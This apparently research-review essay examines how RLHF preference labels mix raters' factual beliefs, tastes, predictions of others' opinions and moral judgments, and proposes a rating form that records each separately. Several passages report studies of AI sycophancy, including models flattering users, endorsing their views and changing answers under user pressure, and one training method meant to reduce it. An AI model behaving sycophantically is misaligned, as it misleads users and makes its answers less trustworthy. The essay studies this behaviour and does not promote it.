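
The illustration holds for a one-word answer if an estimate from full replies also applies to single words. The effect it shows nearly disappears for a paragraph. When replies differ in length, no single exponent describes the change.

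The bias can still do harm in long replies, because it affects which kind of reply a model produces as well as which exact words. Suppose the starting model writes in a familiar style 60% of the time and in an unusual but equally good style 40% of the time, and that each familiar reply is one standard deviation more typical per token. The odds ratio of 1.42 corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.42, or about 0.35. Training multiplies the odds by $e^{0.35/0.1}$, about 33, which raises the familiar style's share to 98%. A modest bias can therefore still greatly reduce variety, even though the exponent from the derivation does not hold.

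Both calculations depend on β, which developers choose. They also assume that optimization reaches the theoretical best and that the penalty compares the trained model with the base model. In practice, developers usually compare the trained model with one that has already learned from sample answers, which may be narrower than the base model.

Narrow output is weak evidence of typicality bias, because small errors in the reward can also cause it. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two equally good replies by e, about 2.7. Random errors would favour unusual replies as often as usual ones, while typicality bias always favours replies that were likely under the base model, so comparing the trained model's most likely replies with the base model's would help tell the two apart.

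The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, asking a model for several replies with a probability for each, doesn't settle the cause either. On a measure of how much jokes differed in meaning, it raised the score from 30.0 to 62.5. But asking for a list of jokes without probabilities raised the score to 58.8, and any model that follows instructions will avoid repeating itself in a list. The result shows that trained models can still produce variety, whatever made them stop doing so by default.

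Preference training seems to have an effect separate from that of other tuning. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports less diverse concepts in models trained on human or AI preferences than in base models or models trained only to follow instructions. Because the comparison includes models trained on AI preferences, it does not show that human raters caused the difference.

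### Replies that agree with the rater or sound sure

A rater may also favour a reply because it repeats what she already thinks. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined pairs of replies from the helpfulness data collected by Bai and colleagues. An AI model described how the replies in each pair differed, and the researchers tested which differences predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors, even with other features held fixed. Because the raters had written the user's side of these conversations, many were judging replies to their own opinions.

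The same year, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write more and less assertive versions of their outputs and asked people to mark the errors (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*). Assertiveness distorted how many factual errors the raters reported, making confident text seem more accurate than it was. Asking about accuracy separately would therefore not have been enough to keep tone from affecting the answers.

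The problem persisted in newer models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the signal limiting flattery. The update also included other changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

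Cheng and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), with about 1,600 participants across two experiments. People who received flattering advice on personal conflicts rated it higher in quality than others rated unflattering advice, and they became more convinced that they were in the right. The advice had changed the belief they used to judge it. A high rating could mean that a participant thought the advice was correct, enjoyed hearing it, or both, and someone who has just been persuaded may not be able to say which.

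Agreement and confidence can be good reasons for choosing a reply. If a rater knows the subject, a reply that matches her belief is more likely to be true, and her choice reflects what she honestly believes is true. Confident wording is useful evidence when a model sounds sure only on questions it usually gets right. These preferences become a problem when raters are mistaken, or when training rewards a confident tone separately from accuracy. To tell whether raters chose a reply because they believed it or because it was comforting, researchers need items with known answers, including some where the true reply is unwelcome or hesitant.

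### Raters who contradict themselves

These analyses all assume that the rater has a definite judgment, however mixed. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered only because they were asked.

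Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four things a label may contain:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter. They recommend dropping it or giving it little weight.
- A constructed preference is a judgment that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It carries some information but can change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misreading the reply.
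- A genuine preference is a real attitude, which should stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

These categories describe whether a rater has a judgment and how firm it is, but not which judgments are blended in it. Blending is especially likely in constructed preferences, since a rater with no settled view may judge by accuracy in one session and by warmth in the next.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries chatted with language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Both use scales that run to 100, and the researchers counted a contradiction when one rater's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PluriHarms figure is hard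 to interpret because it includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful than the other.

They report that the median PRISM rater contradicted herself on 56% of her similar pairs, and conclude that contradiction is routine for a typical rater. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. Both figures can be correct only if a minority of raters with many pairs were unusually consistent, or if the median leaves out people who never contradicted themselves. The overall rate is the safer guide to how many labels are affected.

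Forty-four of the PRISM contradictions involved an identical prompt and reply from the same model, with scores that differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

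The 44 cases were chosen because they were contradictory, so these numbers describe the kinds of contradiction, not how common each kind of label is in PRISM. A contradiction counted as a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so the finding that every contradiction about generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from the definition. PRISM participants also saw replies from up to four models to an opening message. A rater might give a greeting 100 beside three worse ones and 50 beside a warmer one, and those scores would reflect a comparison that the scale doesn't record.

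PluriHarms treats three pairs of prompts as equivalent except in wording. A rater's two scores were within 15 points in 71% of the 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, and raters put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points about 8% of the time.

In the most extreme case, one rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference that followed the surface wording. But one request mentions ignoring alarms, while the other refers to maximizing power output and describes the danger in technical terms. A rater who knows little about reactors could object just as firmly to dangerous requests in both cases and fail to recognise that one of them was dangerous. The harm score combines the rater's values with her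 factual expectations, so the contradiction alone can't show which of these changed between the two requests.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The contradictions in PluriHarms matter more because they did not cancel out. Raters who contradicted themselves less than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

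They read this as evidence that unstable judgments make the combined verdict too permissive. The scale could produce some of the same pattern. A rater who gives every prompt between 90 and 100 can never differ from herself by 15 points, so she counts as perfectly consistent however little she thinks about each one. A rater who uses the middle of the scale can vary by that much. Removing inconsistent raters would then keep the strict ones, whether or not their judgments were better. Some close verdicts would also flip if the same number of raters were removed at random, so only the flips in excess of that baseline are evidence about inconsistency.

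For these reasons, the 18.6% figure is good evidence that the choice of raters affects safety labels, but weaker evidence that the filtered verdicts are closer to the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company can't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters. It has to repeat some items and check whether each rater answers them the same way.

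### Consistent raters can still blend

A rater can pass every repetition test and still give answers that mix several judgments. Suppose one rater scores the two replies about back pain out of 10 for how likely they are to be correct and for how much she likes them. Reply A gets 8 and 3, and reply B gets 5 and 9. If she always weights the two scores equally, A averages 5.5 and B averages 7, so she chooses B every time, under any equivalent wording. A second rater with the same tastes who considers only which reply she likes also chooses B every time.

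Changing one quality of a response can distinguish these raters, but repeating the question can't. If an editor adds a serious medical error to B without changing its tone, the first rater's correctness score for B might fall to 1, lowering B's average to 5, and she will switch to A. The second rater will stay with B. This test needs pairs in which accuracy and appeal vary separately, and such pairs are rare in ordinary preference data.

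Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related problem, in which raters read the same criterion differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will look like reliable raters who disagree. The researchers recommend interviewing raters about what they think the criterion means, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. A company might be able to address disagreement about values with separate models for different users, but it needs a better rating form if raters are answering different questions.

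A rater can give inconsistent labels without blending what is likely with what is desirable. She may be trying to judge accuracy alone but misclick because she is tired, or she may rightly change her answer after reading about the topic between sessions. Consistency tests help find labels that carry little information of any kind, but they don't show whether a rater with stable labels was judging what is likely, what is desirable, or a mix of both.

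### When a model's samples drift towards the ideal

If human labels mix the likely with the desirable, models trained on them might do the same. Bear and Knobe found that people mix the two when they judge what is normal, and Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) adapted that line of research to language models in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*.

Researchers invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. Each number came with a grade. In one version more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a control version the best grades went to hours near the mean. The researchers then asked the model either to give the average or to pick a sample number, and ran each version 100 times.

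| Which hours earned the best grades | Average reported by GPT-4 | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The model reported the average correctly each time, but its picks moved towards the better grades. The shift was much larger downwards than upwards, which the grades alone don't explain. Random grades or no grades produced no significant shift. One reason for caution is that "Pick a sample number", after a list full of grades, could reasonably mean either a good example or a random draw.

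Another experiment supplied no grades and covered 500 real quantities, such as hours of television. The researchers asked for the average, the ideal and, in separate conversations, just the number of hours a person watches. GPT-4 gave usable answers, with different averages and ideals, for 444 quantities. Its plain answer fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of them (68%), against 50% expected by chance. In a medical version with 35 lists of symptoms, the model's recovery times fell on the ideal side in 26 cases. Its ideal was usually a faster recovery than its average, so a hospital that planned discharges from such answers would tend to send patients home too soon.

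This shift resembles what would happen if raters had rewarded desirable answers to factual questions. But Sivaprasad and colleagues also found it in most of the base models they tested, which have had no training on human ratings.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
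| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The figures give the share of quantities for which the model's answer fell on the ideal side of the average. Across the five pairs, this share averaged about 62% for the base versions and 69% for the tuned versions, so roughly two-thirds of the tuned models' excess over 50% was present before tuning. The base version of the largest Llama 3 model showed a stronger shift than the tuned version of the smaller one.

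Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that the shift begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and that RLHF makes it worse, though they list its origin as an open question. Ordinary writing is a plausible source. People write a great deal about how much exercise or sleep people should get, and a model trained on that text could mix advice with description before any rater sees its replies.

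The increase after tuning may not come from human feedback alone, because tuned models have usually also learned from sample answers that people or other models wrote. Those answers may be tidier and more sensible than ordinary life. Tuning could also make a model worse at drawing at random, without teaching it any ideal. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes failures in simulated surveys to such a defect in each draw, and its comparison with base models suggests that tuning causes it. This defect would explain narrow samples better than samples that lean towards the ideal.

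The direction of the shift is another reason to doubt that it came from human feedback. If raters had passed on their own ideals, models should lean most for roughly the same quantities as people do. Sivaprasad and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between the two. This is only modest evidence, because the raters who trained these models may have had different ideals from the people in the comparison.

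A larger comparison has the same difficulty. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted people's decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, where people retaliate and build reputations, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The tuned model predicted better more often in one-shot games, by about 4 to 1, and in choices between lotteries, by about 2 to 1.

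Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models predict what people endorse instead of what they do. But in the one-shot games, tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only her own move. This equilibrium is "normative" in the sense of rational self-interest, which differs from what people endorse. In some games it involves betraying a partner, which raters would be unlikely to approve of. The tuned models had also typically learned from sample answers as well as preferences.

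To isolate the effect of human feedback, researchers could train three copies of a model that has already learned from sample answers, using the same pairs of replies and changing only the labels. Raters would choose the better reply for the first copy and the more accurate reply for the second, while the third would get random labels. If plain answers about hours of television moved towards the ideal only in the first copy, the likely cause would be the question put to raters.

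## Rating forms that record each judgment separately

A company can ask a rater for two judgments separately. One kind of form asks which of two replies she would choose, then what share of other raters would choose each. Her choice is a first-order answer, and her forecast is a second-order answer. Together, these answers show whether opinion is divided in the way raters believe it is, which ordinary preference labels can't show.

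Researchers have used such pairs to reward honesty when nobody can check the truth, and to find the correct answer when most people are wrong. Both methods were designed for questions unlike those in preference data, so a company has to choose carefully which of the four judgments to apply them to.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004. Each rater picks an answer and predicts what share of raters will pick each option. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share who pick answer k, and $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for that share. A rater who picks k and predicts the shares $y_1, \dots, y_m$ earns

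$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The first term is positive when her answer is more common than raters predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. α sets how much forecasts count, and when it is 1, the scores add up to zero.

A rater's honest answer is also her best guess at which answer will do surprisingly well, which is what the first term rewards. *Collective Revelation* illustrates the method with a question of pure taste, whether people prefer red or white wine. By Dawes's argument, a rater who likes red can treat her own taste as some evidence that red is popular. White-wine drinkers lack that evidence, so she thinks their forecasts for red are too low and make the average forecast too low as well. She therefore sees red as the answer most likely to beat its forecast.

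This reasoning needs strong assumptions:

- Before considering their own tastes, all raters have the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided.
- Each rater's answer is an independent draw from the true division of opinion, and raters with different answers make different forecasts.
- There are many raters. Later versions of the method work with as few as two or three.
- Everyone else answers honestly. The theorem says only that nobody gains by being the one person who lies, and a group that coordinates can sometimes earn as much or more by lying.

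*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for eliciting people's beliefs when there is no known answer to check them against. Published data show that people often start from very different beliefs, so the assumption that they start from the same ones is doubtful in practice.

### When the less popular answer wins

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two answers for a different purpose. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than raters predicted. One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

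Suppose 60% of raters choose A (yes), 40% choose B (no), and the average prediction is 75% for A and 25% for B. B wins because its share is 15 points higher than predicted, while A's is 15 points lower.

A model with two possible worlds explains why this can work. If A were true, 90% of people would choose it. If B is true, only 60% choose A, because some people know better. Raters know these two percentages but not which world they live in. Suppose they start with odds of 4 to 3 in favour of A and then update on their own answer by Bayes' rule. A rater who leans towards A now gives A a chance of 2/3 and predicts that 80% will choose it. A rater who leans towards B gives A a chance of 1/4 and predicts 67.5%. The average forecast is

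$$0.60 \times 80\% + 0.40 \times 67.5\% = 75\%$$

The share of raters who choose A is 90% if A is true and 60% if B is true. Raters are unsure which is true, so they all forecast a share for A between 60% and 90%. The true answer therefore always gets a larger share than raters forecast.

The same numbers show how the truth serum rewards honesty. The table gives the first term of each rater's expected score if everyone else is honest. When the group is large, the second term doesn't depend on which answer she gives.

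| Rater's real answer | Expected score if she reports A | Expected score if she reports B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| B | −0.13 | +0.19 |

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with two possible answers, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. In one study, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and in another, art professionals and laypeople priced artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive art is rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge once per person. Raters of medical replies could go wrong in the same way if they all believe that a careful doctor orders a scan.

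The rule cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The general-knowledge study was the only one to use Mechanical Turk, where many raters are recruited. Its participants' average forecasts lay between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, compared with 22% in the other studies. Forecasts close to an even split leave the majority verdict almost unchanged. Raters who know nothing about each other's views may well give such forecasts.

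### Why surprise can't settle a preference

The rule depends on a fact that influences how people answer. More people would say yes about Philadelphia if yes were true, but no comparable fact makes red wine the correct preference. If 60% of raters prefer reply A and the average forecast was 75%, the company learns that raters overestimate how many of them prefer A. Training its model to produce B would go against what most of them like.

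Moral questions are harder to classify. *Surprising Popularity*, a 2017 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the method could apply to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. That could be right if there are moral facts and the people who see them more clearly also know their view is uncommon, but nobody has a set of correct answers to test either condition against.

Without those conditions, a moral view's surprising popularity shows only that more people hold it than others expect. This was true of Saudi men's support for women working outside the home, but it would also be true of a prejudice that people hold privately and rarely admit.

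### Rankings of countries, films and paintings

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected the largest public set of paired answers in *SP-Rank*. They recruited 1,152 people on Mechanical Turk, who gave 12,384 answers. A participant might rank the United States, Russia, Vietnam, the United Kingdom and Kenya by population, then predict the other participants' most common ranking. Other questions were about the lifetime earnings of films and the auction prices of paintings.

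Some of the nine response formats required a full ranking, and others required only the top one, two or three items. Two formats had no prediction, so there were fewer than 12,384 true pairs. The number would be about 8,800 if participants used the formats equally often.

Hosseini and colleagues combined the answers into rankings of 36 or 50 items and compared them with the true order using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Their voting rules included Copeland, which counts how many other items each item beats head to head, and Maximin, which scores each item by its worst head-to-head result.

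| Own answer | Prediction | Voting rule | Votes alone | Votes and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of four | Ranking of four | Copeland | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Ranking of four | Ranking of four | Maximin | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Top three of five | Ranking of five | Copeland | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Top three of five | Ranking of five | Maximin | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Top one of five | Top one of five | Maximin | 0.40 | 0.38 |

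Predictions helped in nearly every comparison, though not in the last row. They helped most when raters gave more than one favourite. The predictions were useful even though participants earned nothing extra for accuracy. Participants earned 50 cents, plus another 50 cents for remembering one of their earlier answers.

The size of the gains is harder to trust. On questions about five countries, votes alone had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.22 with the true order, which is strangely low, since most people know that the United States has more inhabitants than Kenya. Careless answers or an unusually weak way of combining the votes could make the predictions look more valuable than they are. The samples were also small, with only about 16 people answering each five-item question in each format.

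Every question in SP-Rank had a factual answer. Hosseini and colleagues call paintings the most subjective of the three subjects, but participants estimated the paintings' prices and did not say which ones they liked. Hosseini and colleagues also suggest using the data to train reward models for RLHF, but they did not try this. SP-Rank is therefore good evidence for asking raters to predict each other's answers on questions of fact, but it did not test questions of taste.

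### Forms that ask only about other people

Some researchers ask raters to predict other people's opinions without separately asking for their own. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to identify small, blurry photographs of things like frogs and trucks. Each person gave the most probable label and its probability, could add a second label, and ticked any labels that were definitely wrong. The form also asked them to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond. The result is a soft label, which spreads 100% over several options instead of choosing one.

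With about six raters per image, the soft labels trained image classifiers roughly as well as single choices from about 51 raters. But they took about twice as long to collect, since six soft labels at 32 seconds each take 192 seconds, and 51 single choices at 1.8 seconds each take about 92. Answers were fairly stable when people saw the same image again. Only about 7% changed their most probable label, and the others changed its probability by 6% on average.

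The probability a rater enters is ambiguous. She may be certain that a photograph shows a frog but expect 30 of 100 workers to call it a cat. She could then enter 100% as her own belief or 70% as her forecast of the workers' answers. A form needs separate fields to distinguish the two.

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on votes from 187 Reddit communities to answer each community in the style its members upvote. To evaluate the model, they explicitly asked raters to predict which of two generated replies would get more upvotes in a given community. About 58% of the raters were at least occasional users of that community. Newcomers first browsed its posts for five to ten minutes.

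The raters favoured the new model's replies 46.5% of the time and the baseline's 37.1%, with modest agreement (Fleiss' κ = 0.36). Kumar and colleagues describe the answers as a proxy for what the community would prefer. Nobody posted the generated replies, so there were no real votes to compare with. But the researchers could have shown raters some of their pairs of real comments with known votes, to measure how well each rater predicts her community's preferences. A company with records of users' choices could do the same.

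### Pay and screening that reward agreement

A company that rewards raters for agreeing, as Krupka and Weber's coordination game does, can collect raters' predictions of each other's opinions without asking for them. In Lehmann's example, a worker who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but is paid for matching another worker should write "lynx", because the other worker probably won't know the exact name.

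*Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing using the Peer Truth Serum* points out that workers paid for consistency do best if they all give the same answer without doing the task. Lehmann describes a similar result in a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Participants reported private information, and their pay depended on other people's reports. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. The setting made this easy, since participants played many rounds, saw the possible payments and could report honestly without effort.

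Paying workers to match the majority can improve accuracy. Rao, Huang and Fu (2013), in *What Will Others Choose*, asked workers to find the place shown in a photograph on a map. Workers paid for matching the majority gave more accurate answers than workers paid for being close to the true location. One plausible reason is that the visible clues pointed most people towards the right area, so thinking about what others would choose discouraged eccentric guesses. The same incentive would reduce accuracy on a medical question with a popular wrong answer.

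Other schemes pay workers extra for agreeing on an unusual answer. Faltings, Jurca and colleagues (2014) tested one of these, the Peer Truth Serum, in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*. They report that it corrected biases workers shared and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

The evidence for the Bayesian Truth Serum is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* compared it with 13 other ways of motivating workers, including pay for agreement and penalties for disagreement. According to Lehmann, the Serum produced more accurate ratings than pay for accuracy did. But in this study and most others, researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most and did not explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and argues that the experiments tested the message rather than the formula.

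Telling people that honesty earns the most seems to work when they have a reason to distort their answers. In one experiment, people who would not have to pay said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who really paid gave 44%. With the message, the hypothetical figure was 47%. In another study, the method made no difference to answers about health and well-being. Lehmann also warns that the message can be false, since honesty earns the most only if the method's assumptions hold and others are honest. Lehmann doesn't yet recommend these schemes for business, which is another reason to pay a flat fee for preferences.

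Screening can remove opinions even if every rater is honest. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer longer replies and 40 always prefer shorter ones. A company tests them on pairs that differ only in length and keeps only the 60 who match the majority. Agreement rises to 100%, and the labels show a unanimous preference for length. In a milder version of this, Kumar and colleagues kept the three raters who agreed most in each community that had more than three, which raises κ even when raters agree by luck. A company can avoid this problem by screening on factual items with known answers and on repeated items, but never on matters of taste.

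### A truth serum for a model's own answers

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum without human raters. The researchers asked a small language model true-or-false questions, each with a statement of what the user believed. The model produced 64 responses to each question, each containing an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The researchers treated each response as a separate respondent, calculated its truth serum score and used that score as the reward in training.

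After training, the model changed its answer on 4% of questions when the user stated an opinion, down from 23%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. When every response repeats the user's view and predicts that all the others will too, each one scores zero, so the model gains nothing from agreeing with itself. Dropping the part of the score that rewards good predictions removed the benefit. However, the Peer Truth Serum, which doesn't ask for predictions, reduced sycophancy by about as much. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the reduction comes from the extra reward for rarer answers.

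The main test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once. The score also reflects the claims the model tends to make, so it can't correct an error that appears in most of the samples. The experiment provides little evidence about human raters, because 64 samples from one model necessarily share the same background assumptions, unlike a group of people.

### Moral judgments with their expected popularity

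Separate fields are already common in research on everyday morality. *Social Chemistry 101*, by Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), is a collection of about 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 in the morning. Workers rated the action from very bad to very good. In a separate field, they estimated what share of people would agree with the rule, in five bands from under 1% to over 99%. Other fields cover legality and the cultural pressure to comply.

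These fields separate a normative judgment from a predicted opinion, much as Bicchieri's survey items do. A user of the data can look for rules that strongly condemn an action but that workers expect people to disagree about. The agreement field is still a forecast and probably leans towards each worker's own view, so a poll would be a better way to find out how many people agree. The fields also don't record the worker's own preference, and a worker may think using the blender is rude without being bothered by it.

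### A form for the back-pain replies

None of the datasets described above covers all four judgments, so the form proposed below draws on their methods to cover them all. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately. The form uses reply A, which is short and advises against a scan, and reply B, which is longer and kinder, suggests a scan, and lists the warning signs.

| Step | Question | Scale | Judgment | What researchers have tested |
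|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the replies appear | Given current evidence, how many of 100 adults like this user would be better off for having a scan now? | 0 to 100, or "I can't judge" | Factual expectation | Bear and Knobe found that people can report an average without mixing in an ideal. Asking before the replies appear is a proposal. |
| 2. After reading both | If you had asked this, which reply would you rather receive? | Five points from "much rather A" to "much rather B" | Own preference | OpenAI used a similar question as a guide for borderline cases. Nobody has tested it beside the other three. |
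| 3 | Of 100 users who ask this and see both replies, how many would choose A? | 0 to 100 | Predicted opinion | Collins and colleagues used imagined workers for images, and Hosseini and colleagues used predictions for factual rankings. |
| 4 | Whatever you or other users like, which reply should the assistant give? | A, B, either, or neither | Normative judgment | Balagopalan and colleagues tested direct verdicts under a written rule. This open wording is a proposal. |

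The factual question comes first because a rater who has already chosen a reply may want her factual answer to support that choice. The question is also about patients and doesn't mention the replies, so a warm tone can't make a claim seem truer. It includes the phrase "given current evidence" because Prelec and colleagues recommend it for questions that nobody can yet answer with certainty.

The form asks for the rater's own preference before her prediction of other users' opinions, so that thinking about other users doesn't influence her preference. The normative question is last because it asks her to set aside what she and other users like, which is easier once she has reported both. With this order, though, she may repeat her earlier choice to seem consistent. Only an experiment can show which order distorts the answers less.

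The form omits some beliefs that matter. For example, whether a reply should list the warning signs depends on how often such pain is an emergency. On a fuller form, raters would also estimate how many patients with this pain have an emergency, out of 10,000 rather than a smaller number because emergencies are rare.

### Which answers enter the reward

Clinicians can supply the factual answers used for the reward, while ordinary raters should answer the factual question only to help the company interpret their other choices. For questions about raters' own preferences and normative judgments, Coyne's roles determine whom to recruit.

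The company can then give each reply y three scores and add them up:

$$r(y) = w_F\, r_F(y) + w_P\, r_P(y) + w_N\, r_N(y)$$

The letters F, P and N stand for facts, own preference and norms. Predicted opinion has no term because a rater's prediction about users isn't a choice a user made. The prediction's purpose is to show how well raters understand users. If predictions match users' real choices, the company could use the predictions instead of raters' own preferences when it wants to please users.

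An invented example shows why it helps to keep the answers separate. Suppose the clinicians' median answer is that a scan would help 5 patients in 100. The company gives a reply 1 point if its advice fits that figure and 0 if it doesn't. A's advice fits and B's doesn't, so A leads by 1 on facts. Of 100 raters, 40 would rather receive A, which gives A a score of ln(40/60), or −0.41, under the Bradley-Terry formula. On the normative question, 35 choose A and 65 choose B, which gives −0.62. If all three scores have a weight of 1, the total is about −0.02 and B wins narrowly.

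The company then checks the factual answers of the 65 raters who said the assistant should give B and finds that 25 of them think a scan would help most patients. It shows these 25 the clinicians' figure and asks the normative question again, and 20 switch to A. The split is now 55 to 45 in favor of A, which raises the normative lead to +0.20 and A's total lead to about 0.80. The other 45 still choose B, perhaps because of the warning signs, and the company keeps their judgment. With a single label, the company could not have corrected the mistaken belief without overruling anybody's values.

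The weights and the cut-off for "fits that figure" are still value judgments. Pass-or-fail checks can also give harsher results than people's direct verdicts. The surprisingly popular rule should not be used for the preference or norm scores. When no expert is available, it could help with the factual score, provided the question can be asked in yes-or-no form and raters also predict each other's answers to it.

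When many raters answer "neither", the company should write a better reply. Here it could combine A's advice with B's list of warning signs, which no weighting of A and B would produce.

### What the form costs

Nobody has timed this form, so any estimate of its cost depends on guesses. Suppose a rater takes 60 seconds to read a pair, 5 seconds to answer one vague question and 40 seconds to answer the form's four questions. At $20 an hour, a pair costs about $0.36 with the single question and $0.56 with the form. The increase is only a little over half because reading takes most of the time in both cases. The percentage increase would be much larger for very short outputs, as it was for Collins and colleagues' images.

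Clinicians would be the main expense. Five clinicians, each paid $120 an hour and spending a minute on a claim, would cost $10 per claim, about 18 times what the rest of the form costs for one rater. To reduce this, a company could reuse their answer for every pair of replies that depends on the same claim, and ask clinicians only about subjects where a mistake could hurt someone.

The company could also give each rater one of the four questions at random. Earlier answers then couldn't influence later ones, and each rater would finish almost as fast as with the single question. But the company could no longer see which normative judgments rest on a mistaken belief, as it could in the example of the 25 raters. One compromise is to use the full form on a few hundred pairs and one random question per rater on the rest.

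### How to test whether the form works

A rater filling in four boxes on a form may form one general impression and enter it four times. The best check is to change one thing at a time for a random half of the raters and see which answers change.

| What the company changes | Answer that should move | Answers that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Raters read a summary of trials in which early scans help more than most people think. Both replies give the same advice and differ only in warmth. | Factual expectation | The other three |
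| An editor makes one reply curt and leaves its content alone. The factual question comes after the replies. | Own preference, and probably predicted opinion | Factual expectation |
| Raters learn that 80% of users chose the longer reply in similar pairs. | Predicted opinion | Factual expectation and own preference |
| Raters learn that many users have no access to a doctor. | Normative judgment | Factual expectation and own preference |

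The first row's condition, that both replies give the same advice, is essential. If one reply recommends a scan and the other doesn't, new evidence about scans ought to change which reply a rater wants and which she thinks the assistant should give. For such pairs, the company should instead check that raters' other answers change mainly among those whose factual answer changed.

The factual answer also has to change after raters read the trials. If it doesn't, the raters may be ignoring the evidence or answering out of habit.

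To test whether question order affects the answers, the company can ask half the raters the preference question before the factual one. About 1,600 answers from each half give the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%. More are needed if each rater gives many answers, because those answers are not independent. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant order effect, but they asked different questions. A small study that finds no difference would be weak evidence that order doesn't matter, so the company should decide beforehand how large a shift it can tolerate.

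Even a form that passes these tests may not produce a better model. To find out, researchers could train some copies of a model on labels from the single question and others on labels from the form, with the same budget for each. On the estimates above, and leaving out the clinicians, 10,000 single labels cost as much as about 6,500 completed forms. The form's labels would therefore have to be useful enough to make up for covering about a third fewer pairs.

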